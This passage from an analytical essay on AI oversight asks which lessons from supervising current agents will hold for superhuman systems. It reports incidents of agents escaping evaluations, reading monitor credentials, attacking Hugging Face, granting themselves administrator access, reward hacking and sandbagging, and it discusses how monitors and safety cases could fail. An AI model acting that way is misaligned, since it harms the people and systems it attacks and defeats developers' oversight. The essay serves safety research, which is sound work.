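Structural secrecy fits OpenAI's account best, because what one team had seen did not inform another team's response. The evidence for normalization of deviance is weaker. In Vaughan's account, decision-makers knew about an anomaly and came to accept it over years. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for less than two months, and its leaders apparently did not know what the messages meant. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue looks more like normalization, because staff already knew about the message board. But one decision is not enough to tell whether they had grown used to such behaviour or misjudged it.

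Anthropic's agents had internet access without needing to break out of anything, although their instructions said they had none. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Information failed to pass between two organisations. Anthropic relied on the outside evaluator's environment, which the evaluator had configured wrongly. Anthropic now wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of stating that there is no access. If someone makes the same mistake again, the agent will at least have been told not to use the internet.

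Neither company blames commercial pressure, the mechanism that Barkett and colleagues put first. Anthropic comes closest when it says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and during that time flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why it had been working so fast, and a company has little reason to blame its own ambitions. An outside investigator could ask a company's managers about commercial pressure, but METR's investigation at OpenAI concentrated on what the agents did and why.

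Anthropic's behaviour that spring is also some evidence that it was learning. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. It did this before it knew of the incidents it disclosed in July, so no public scandal had forced it to act. Anthropic was careful about the dangers it was looking for, but by its own account the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the failure occurred there.

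These accounts also show how an organisation's lapses can shape a model's behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI found a similar problem in its own training. Axios describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a security flaw to copy the original, and received a reward for it.

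A company that vets its training tasks badly may therefore produce a model that is harder to supervise. Anthropic does not think cheating in training explains all misaligned behaviour, but the result suggests that quality control will matter at least as much for stronger models, which might learn to cheat in ways that reviewers find harder to recognise. Better organisation could also prevent some failures before anyone has to detect them.

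Lessons do not spread automatically, even among organisations working with similar systems. In August Anthropic advised its partners to confirm that any challenge they set an agent could be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its own agents. About seven weeks after Anthropic's advice, Trajectory Labs set the impossible task that led agents to probe Epoch AI's website. It said the agents ran on Google's Gemini. Anthropic's advice was public, but nothing required other companies to follow it. OpenAI's new escalation rules mainly concerned its own staff, and the company took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach after finding it.

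### Whether AI companies can learn in time

High-reliability practices developed in organisations that repeat the same operations and see the results quickly. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes many times a day and knows within seconds if something has gone wrong. AI researchers often do something for the first time, and a flaw in their work may stay hidden for months, so critics expect many of these practices to fail in AI laboratories. Checklists work in aviation because people understand routine operations well. Laboratory staff who lack this understanding may come to see a checklist as a ritual and skip it, which would itself be normalization of deviance.

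However, some of an AI company's work is routine. A company may run the same evaluation thousands of times, and someone can check beforehand whether the environment is connected to the internet. This check could have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. It would not have found the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. But high-reliability organisations also prepare for failures they have never seen, and OpenAI could likewise have practised responding to an escape.

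Deciding whether a new model is safe is much less routine, and companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may offer a better comparison. They also build something new each time and can lose billions if it has a serious fault. Many of them have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find faults. A car company can start on a few streets in good weather and expand as it gains experience. This approach should suit AI models as long as the testers can recognise a fault. People testing a self-driving car can recognise a crash, but people testing a superhuman AI researcher may not be able to tell when its work is wrong.

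Lessons about organisations can also take years to put into practice. Hospitals began trying to adopt high-reliability practice around 2007. Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero after eight or nine years of changes to management and culture. It counted only departures from the standard of care that did more than minor harm, so the figure depends partly on how strictly staff applied that standard. Even if the whole improvement was real, an AI company releasing a major model every four months would release 24 in eight years.

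Companies can change their rules much faster. OpenAI published its new procedures less than six weeks after linking its agents to the attack. Changing how people behave under pressure takes longer, because an engineer must believe that her colleagues will support her if she stops an expensive run over what turns out to be a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute limit helps by making a pause the expected response when nobody can rule out a severe problem, which reverses the shift in the burden of proof that occurred at NASA. Staff may still learn to clear alerts too readily, especially if most are false, so the company would need to watch how they use the rule over several years.

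A company's culture changes slowly, which is a reason to start changing it with today's systems even if many technical lessons will stop applying. A company that waits for a superhuman system before teaching its staff to stop work may not have time to teach them. But if AI improves as quickly as its developers expect, even a company that starts now may not finish in time.

### A reactor does not study its operators

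Most of the machines in the high-reliability studies had no aims of their own. When a valve sticks, the timing has nothing to do with whether the operators are distracted, and a repair does not prompt it to fail in a new way. OpenAI's agents, however, found another way out after the company rebuilt its software service. According to Axios, the stored secrets they read at OpenAI included credentials for part of the oversight system, the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. That tool raised the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents, but a more capable agent with those credentials might have tried to prevent the alert.

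An adversary can also make a good safety habit dangerous. A high-reliability organisation spreads news of an anomaly as widely as possible, and OpenAI might have responded sooner if it had done so in May. But if agents work throughout a company and can read its internal messages, an announcement that investigators have noticed a particular kind of misbehaviour would also warn the agents to avoid it. The company would have to keep some findings within a small group, and would then risk the structural secrecy that contributed to earlier accidents.

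This conflict is familiar to organisations that guard against hostile insiders. Banks and armies often cannot tell which of their people would steal or spy, so they try to limit what any one person can do. One version of this, which security engineers call least privilege, gives each person or program access only to what its task requires. Accountants separate duties so that the employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it, and auditors look for records that the employee could not have altered.

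Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar protections for AI systems, as does DeepMind's plan to treat a model as an untrusted insider. Anthropic strengthened several of its own in 2026. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to verify one another's identity. These measures do not depend on anyone recognising a harmful intention, so they are better suited to a strategic system than most safety practices are.

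These lessons nevertheless come from experience with human insiders, whose abilities are limited in familiar ways. A dishonest employee works at human speed and is seldom much cleverer than everyone who might investigate. Fear of prison deters many people, while an agent that expects to fail its task anyway may have nothing to lose. Separating duties also depends on two employees being unlikely to be dishonest together, but two copies of a model may share faults. A company can also lose the separation without noticing, as Bashi AI did when coding agents approved changes through their technical lead's account.

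Fraud investigators also rely heavily on tips from the fraudster's colleagues. OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part in the Hugging Face attack because they considered it unethical, and that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model therefore do not always behave alike. But METR found none that reported the attack to a person, so a company that depended on such reports would not have learned of it.

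Removing an insider may also be less effective with AI. A bank can dismiss a dishonest cashier, change the locks and expect the thefts to stop. Axios reports that in a separate run at OpenAI on 19 July, another model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed the danger while the keys still worked.

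Auditors also need to recognise a suspicious transaction, and a superhuman system might hide a theft in accounts that no auditor could follow. Restrictions on access avoid this problem if the system cannot break them, but people give up more by restricting the system as it becomes more useful. The three people in the invented software team could keep their strong agent away from the payment database with little inconvenience while they were still able to repair the database themselves. If they lost that ability and payments failed one night, they would have to choose between leaving customers unable to pay and giving the agent access.

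## How can one tell in advance which lessons will carry over?

A lesson about oversight comes with a reason why it held, and people can ask whether that reason will last before a superhuman system exists. Most of what they have learned from overseeing current AI depends on at least one of four conditions:

- the overseer can recognise a bad result;
- the system's failures do not depend on whether anyone is watching;
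- people can repair a mistake after they find it;
- people can keep up with the amount of work.

One can judge whether a lesson will carry over by identifying the conditions that made it true and looking for evidence that they will still hold when the system is more capable.

### What each condition requires

Whether an overseer can recognise a bad result depends partly on what the system produces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that people who oversaw older AI systems mostly checked one output at a time, such as a risk score. A long text or a program often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Bad results are therefore already harder to recognise from a coding agent than from a tool that looks for bleeding in a scan.

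The hardest thing to find out is whether being watched affects when a system fails, since a harmless system and one waiting for a chance to do harm can both have clean records.

People easily overlook the need for repair because they have so far survived their mistakes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the checks that other fields rely on, such as the pharmacist who reviews a doctor's prescription before the patient gets the drug. These checks have often failed. Peer reviewers have let fraud through, and a captain at Tenerife did not listen to his co-pilot. Institutions then rebuilt the checks in response. An institution can learn this way only if it survives its mistakes and has time to correct them. With AI the correction may be slow, since Gaube and colleagues note that intervening can mean retraining a model or changing its data.

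Keeping up is the easiest condition to measure, often just by timing the reviewers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who spent as little as twenty seconds approving an AI targeting system's output, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". It recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need to judge independently. Any organisation could run that check on its current reviewers.

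### Eight lessons

The table applies the test to lessons about the AI, the people who supervise it and the organisations they work for.

| Lesson | About | What it depends on | Will it carry over to superhuman systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought reveals misconduct | The AI | The model writes its plans down whether or not anyone reads them, and readers understand them | Doubtful |
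| Tests can expose a model that underperforms on purpose | The AI | The model is bad at hiding what it can do | Doubtful |
| Agents with impossible tasks look for ways around their limits | The AI | How developers train the agents | Uncertain, but safer to assume so |
| People stop reading what they approve | Supervisors | Many requests, almost all harmless | Probably |
| A careful second reader finds the mistakes | Supervisors | Recognising a bad result and keeping up | Only for work that people can still judge |
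| A developer's low estimate of risk gives a false sense of control | Organisations | The developer's interest in the answer | Probably |
| Organisations become safer by learning from failures | Organisations | Recognising failures and being able to repair them | Only for failures that people notice and survive |
| Restricting an agent's access limits the harm it can do | Organisations | The restrictions hold, and people can manage without the access | Partly |

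Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, shows why an oversight method's good record may not be enough to show that it will carry over. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that some models can sandbag when testers ask them to. The institute has methods for detecting this, but expects that they may work less well as models improve. It had not caught any model sandbagging on purpose during its own test runs. This could be because models do not do it, or because they do it too well for the methods to detect.

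The lesson about developers' estimates is more likely to carry over because it does not require anyone to understand the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws it from earlier technological disasters, in which organisations often underestimated risk and accepted a manufacturer's assurance that failure was improbable. A company that had spent billions on a superhuman system would have at least as strong a motive to believe its own assurances.

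Some lessons depend on things outside the four conditions, such as how developers train an agent, so the list can't replace thinking about each case. Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and describe the decisions that could have caused the failure. This could uncover a condition that nobody had thought to write down because it had always held.

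### Testing the software team's approval rule

Suppose the hypothetical software team reports that no serious fault has reached a customer since it began requiring a second person's approval. The team has only used this rule with its weak agent, and wants to know whether it will work equally well with the strong one.

The team first considers the amount of work. Two people can approve changes, and each can read 12 carefully in a day, for a total of 24. The weak agent produced 15 a day, so they had time to spare. If the strong agent produces 60 a day, they can read at most 40% of them with the same care. The team would learn this within a week, long before it had any evidence about subtle faults.

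To test whether the reviewers can recognise a bad change, a colleague could choose some changes the reviewers approved the day before and ask them to explain each one without the agent's help. If they can explain only half, about 12 of the 60 changes a day get the kind of review that gave the team its good record, although the rule still requires an approval for all 60.

The rule never covered the agent's night repairs, so the team's experience with the rule provides no evidence about unwatched work. The team can review some of those repairs afterwards, but a strategic agent might notice the reviews.

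Some changes are more likely to be repairable than others. The team can refund customers if the agent makes the product charge them twice, but it can't make their home addresses private again once the agent has published them.

The rule therefore carries over to part of the work. The team could limit the strong agent to 24 changes a day, accept only those that a reviewer can explain, and keep the agent away from data whose release would be irreversible. The team would then give up at least 60% of what the agent can produce, and its competitors might not adopt the same limits.

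It could instead have another AI system read everything. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents. In March 2026 it covered about 99.9% of their traffic, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and passed only suspicious cases to people. This largely solves the problem of volume. But somebody still has to recognise a bad result, and a review after the session helps only if the damage can still be prevented or undone by then. High coverage can also be misleading if the dangerous work happens outside the monitored traffic. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluation from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

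### Why failures carry over better than successes

A result on easy cases sets an upper limit for hard ones, so a low result is more informative than a high one. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands. A subtle command from a superhuman agent would be harder to spot, so people in the same position should catch no more than that. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but its rate on subtle ones could be anything from 0% to 89%.

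Testing methods on weak systems is worthwhile because developers can discard the methods that fail and spend their time on the rest. But they would be wrong to assume that a method that passes will also work on strong systems.

The reasoning assumes that the hard case has all the difficulties of the easy one, plus others. But sometimes a more capable system removes a difficulty, and then a failure does not carry over. An agent may give a wrong account of its work because it has lost track of what it did, and a better agent might remember. Methods that use AI to help the overseer may fail today because the helper is too weak to find the flaw. Researchers who abandon a method because of such failures could be giving up too early. The method would need testing again for deception, though, because the same improvement could make a dishonest agent's account more convincing.

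We also can't learn much from a method's failure if nobody used the method properly. The testers had little at stake, and people might read more carefully if they believed the system could cause a catastrophe. Fear would not keep them attentive forever, but because it might help, 13.6% is a less certain upper limit than it appears from the arithmetic.

An agent's clumsiness can also give a monitor successes that won't last. If a monitor catches an agent because the agent forgot to delete a log, the monitor's success depends on a mistake that a better agent would not make. Before relying on the monitor, its developers need to ask how it caught the agent and whether it would have done so without the mistake.

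### A safety case that relied on ordinary oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Showing that Gemini lacked either ability would therefore be enough to make the case, and DeepMind offered test results on both.

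*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of the argument. The six reviewers spent about four person-months in total trying to show that the system was not safe. One of their main targets was the claim that a model would need so much stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same level of skill. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing the analogy.

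The analogy between AI agents and employees depends on three premises. The first is that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, the second is that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and the third is that agents and employees are alike in the ways that matter for oversight. The reviewers thought DeepMind had established none of the three.

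The reviewers cited two accidents against the claim about past oversight. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change with access to something important got through the ordinary controls without any stealth.

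The other two premises fail where the four conditions fail. An AI system can produce more than people have time to review, and people may trust it more as time passes. If it is superhuman at programming, reviewers may not understand a harmful change even if the system does not try to hide it. It can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reads a session within half an hour of its end, might have reported Knight Capital's problem only after the firm had lost most of the money. DeepMind listed several of these differences but did not show why its argument holds despite them. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of cases.

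The counterexamples are weaker than they look. The reviewers' definition of severe harm includes a loss of more than $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate, covert harm. The CrowdStrike case still weakens DeepMind's argument, because a saboteur could have submitted the same update and called it a mistake. But a rare accident among many updates doesn't show how often sabotage would succeed.

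The reviewers also questioned what the tests had shown about Gemini. It did badly on one that required breaking rules strategically over a long task, but this could reflect poor planning rather than poor stealth, and developers are working hard to improve planning. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness could be solved in much the same way, by noticing that the task required changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged the results to be only weak evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. They added that safety engineers dealing with severe hazards usually have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion cases without a failure to establish that, even for a system that did not behave strategically.

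They did not claim that Gemini was dangerous, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could criticize.

One useful recommendation for judging transfer is that a safety case should state how long it is valid and what would invalidate it, such as a jump in capability or a new use. This matters especially for DeepMind's argument, which relied on the model lacking abilities that the company was trying to give it. Tests of stealth also become unreliable over time, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will hide that ability and pass them.

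### How current oversight could wear out

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that UK AISI published in May 2026, looks more broadly at which properties of current AI systems make oversight possible. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four sources of information for overseers, and the table gives an example of how each could become less useful.

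| Source of information | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models reason in internal states instead of text |
| The system's external actions | Harmful actions no longer look harmful |
| Activations, the internal signals of a model's computation | Models use concepts that people do not share |
| Communication between AI systems | Systems store their memories in a form that people cannot read |

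Two months after the report appeared, agents attacked Hugging Face. They wrote to one another in ordinary language, so investigators could reconstruct their plan. If the agents had exchanged numbers that only models could interpret, the logs would have been far less useful.

The experts disagreed about several things that affect how long current methods will keep working. Some, but not all, expected today's models to be replaced by models that reason without text, which would remove one of the best sources of information, the model's written reasoning. They also disagreed about whether watching and blocking a system's actions would prevent harm well enough for developers to deploy a model without being sure of its aims. They differed over honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, since a model that resists may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. They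 were also divided over training models to be honest about what they do, since a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to state which properties their safety arguments rely on, measure them regularly and forecast whether they will last, so that the arguments "do not silently expire". For example, a developer may argue that a model can't plan serious sabotage without writing its reasoning down. This argument holds only while the model is bad at working things out silently. The developer can test how hard a problem the model can solve when it has to answer at once. If that ability grows from one version to the next, the argument weakens, even if the monitor that reads the reasoning raises no more alarms than before. Taylor and colleagues also recommend keeping the most informative sources out of training and using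 several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Existing methods largely work well on today's systems, according to a UK AISI report. Jordan Taylor, its first author, personally thinks people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad, but that they may be playing on "easy-mode". Even now, they have much more trouble finding flaws the model itself is unaware of, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers). Overseers should therefore expect to struggle with backdoors in stronger models too. Greater capability could remove this problem, however, if the model knew enough about itself to report the flaw and was honest.

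The report's ratings of how likely and how serious each problem is cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, not substantially superhuman systems. They reflect the judgement of AISI's researchers, and the experts interviewed may not all agree. A method that the researchers expect to fail in that period is a poor candidate for supervising anything stronger, but one they expect to survive may or may not work on a superhuman system.

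### Measuring the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the oversight gap, which is how much oversight a company's AI research needs minus how much it gets. A company with enough trained reviewers can still have a gap if it decides that using them would take too much time. More automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

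The two quantities have no common unit, so one can't literally be subtracted from the other. Chan and colleagues instead propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, several of which indicate whether the gap is growing. A company could check how often its safeguards catch an agent instructed to sabotage research, record how much time researchers spend on review, and list the actions that agents may take without approval.

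The most direct measure comes from finished work. The company takes a random sample of what its agents produced and records how people reviewed each item, which defects came to light, how serious they were and when somebody found them. Suppose 2% of changes turn out to be defective after a careful review, and 6% after a quick glance. If the share that gets a careful review falls from 80% to 30%, the overall defect rate rises from 2.8% to 4.8%. The rates within each group have not changed, so the company can attribute the rise to less careful review rather than worse agents. If the rate after careful review rose from 2% to 4%, the agents' work would need more oversight than before.

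Such comparisons can mislead if people save careful reviews for the riskiest changes. They also include only the defects that somebody eventually recognises, which is the same weakness as in the log for system B. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures show a problem only after it has developed. Even a count of agents' attempts at sabotage is hard to interpret, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions may look as if it was working against them. The count could therefore fall as agents become more competent, even if they become no more trustworthy.

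### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues object that these measures do not specify when a company should stop. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, which would set a limit by checking whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it.

Auditors from outside the company would first learn how the company works, much as new technical staff do. They would follow its research and choose pieces to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs such as very little human review. They would prepare without telling the researchers involved, then call them to a meeting at short notice so the researchers had no time to study. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one researcher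 would have to show that they had understood it when the team accepted the work.

The team would need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the results well. The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team could appeal. After a failure, the company could not release anything that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

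A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all projects would fail and auditors choose *n* projects at random, the chance that at least one of those fails is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If 5% would fail, reaching 99% would take 90 audits, and 17 audits would find no failures about 42% of the time. For rarer problems, the auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

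A drop in how much reviewers write may be a warning sign. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code roughly halved between early 2024 and mid-2026. They take this as a hint that people are paying less attention. But the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written more comments in total and still fallen behind.

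An audit directly tests whether people can keep up and whether they know enough to recognise a bad result. It could detect the loss of either before an accident happens. It does not test whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, which Bodkin and colleagues leave to control techniques. It also does not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field could pass an audit that did. A team could therefore understand everything about how it trained a model and still not know what the model will do.

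The auditors must also be experts. If a superhuman agent gave its team a clear but wrong explanation, the team might repeat it sincerely and the auditors might accept it. The audits work best for detecting a decline in understanding while some people still have it.

No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop any work. The pilot could also compare the grades with defects that later appeared in the same projects, to find out whether teams that can explain their work miss fewer errors.
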